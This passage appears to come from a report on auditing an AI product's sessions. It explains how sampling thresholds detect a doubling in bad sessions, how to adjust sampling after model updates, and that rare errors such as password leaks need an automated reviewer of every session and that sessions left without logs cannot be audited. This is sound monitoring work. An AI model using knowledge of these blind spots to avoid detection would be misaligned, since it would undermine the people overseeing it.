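The company can notice a doubling sooner if it compares each month with a long-run average instead of the previous month's estimate, which is itself uncertain. At the usual rates, the random sample contains about six bad sessions a month. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find 12 or more, it would have a false alarm in roughly one month in 50 and detect a doubling about 60% of the time. The threshold needs recalculating if the share of high-risk sessions changes. After a model update, the company can double both drawing rates, which shortens the wait for a 400-session estimate from three months to about six weeks.

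Finding errors as rare as a password leak in one session in 3,000 still requires an automated reviewer that reads every session. Neither the audit nor the reviewer can find an error in a session that left no log.
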